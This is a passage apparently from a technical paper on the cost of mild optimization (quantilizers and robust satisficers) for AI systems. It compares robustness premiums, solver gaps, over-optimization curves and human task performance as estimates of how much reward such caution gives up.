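| Cost margins | Satisficing | The margin limits the loss and shows which choices remain | Too high if read as the actual loss, too low for quantilization |
| Solver gaps | Satisficing | The solver stops at the first plan it can prove is good enough | Too high as the solver's own loss, far too low for a mild optimizer |

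A quantilizer's nominal cost is itself a robustness premium against hidden costs, so the mathematics of nominal premiums carries over. The published percentages do not, because they describe protection against errors in a problem's data. In the knapsack problem, the premium for uncertain weights was 1.4%, and no adjustment to that figure would predict the quantilizer's loss, which was 8% or 0.8% depending on whom it imitated.

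Out-of-sample results are useful only for small amounts of caution. Gotoh and colleagues found that a little caution hardly changed the average reward on resampled data, and the same should hold for a robust satisficer whose target is just below the optimum. They note that their theory does not cover large amounts of caution, and their experiments suggest that the average reward falls increasingly fast there. A designer who worries that the goal is incomplete may well want that much caution.

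The over-optimization curves come from experiments in which researchers expected the proxy to fail. Those experiments seldom report the loss when the proxy is accurate, which is more relevant to a task whose objective may be nearly complete.

Cost margins and solver gaps limit a satisficer's loss in advance, as any fixed aspiration level does. In the energy studies, a margin of a few per cent often leaves room for very different plans. The studies do not give the average loss from picking one of those plans at random, which would depend on how many are near the bottom of the margin.

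For quantilization, measurements of how well people already do the task are a better source than any of the five. A quantilizer's average proxy score is never lower than its base distribution's, so when that distribution is people's behavior, their average shortfall from the optimum is an upper limit on the nominal cost at every *q*. For the participants in Murawski and Bossaerts' experiment, that limit is 2.6% on average and ranges from 1.0% to 4.2% across individual problems. It also depends on whom the system imitates, since the best participant fell 0.7% short of the optimum on average and the worst fell 11.1% short.
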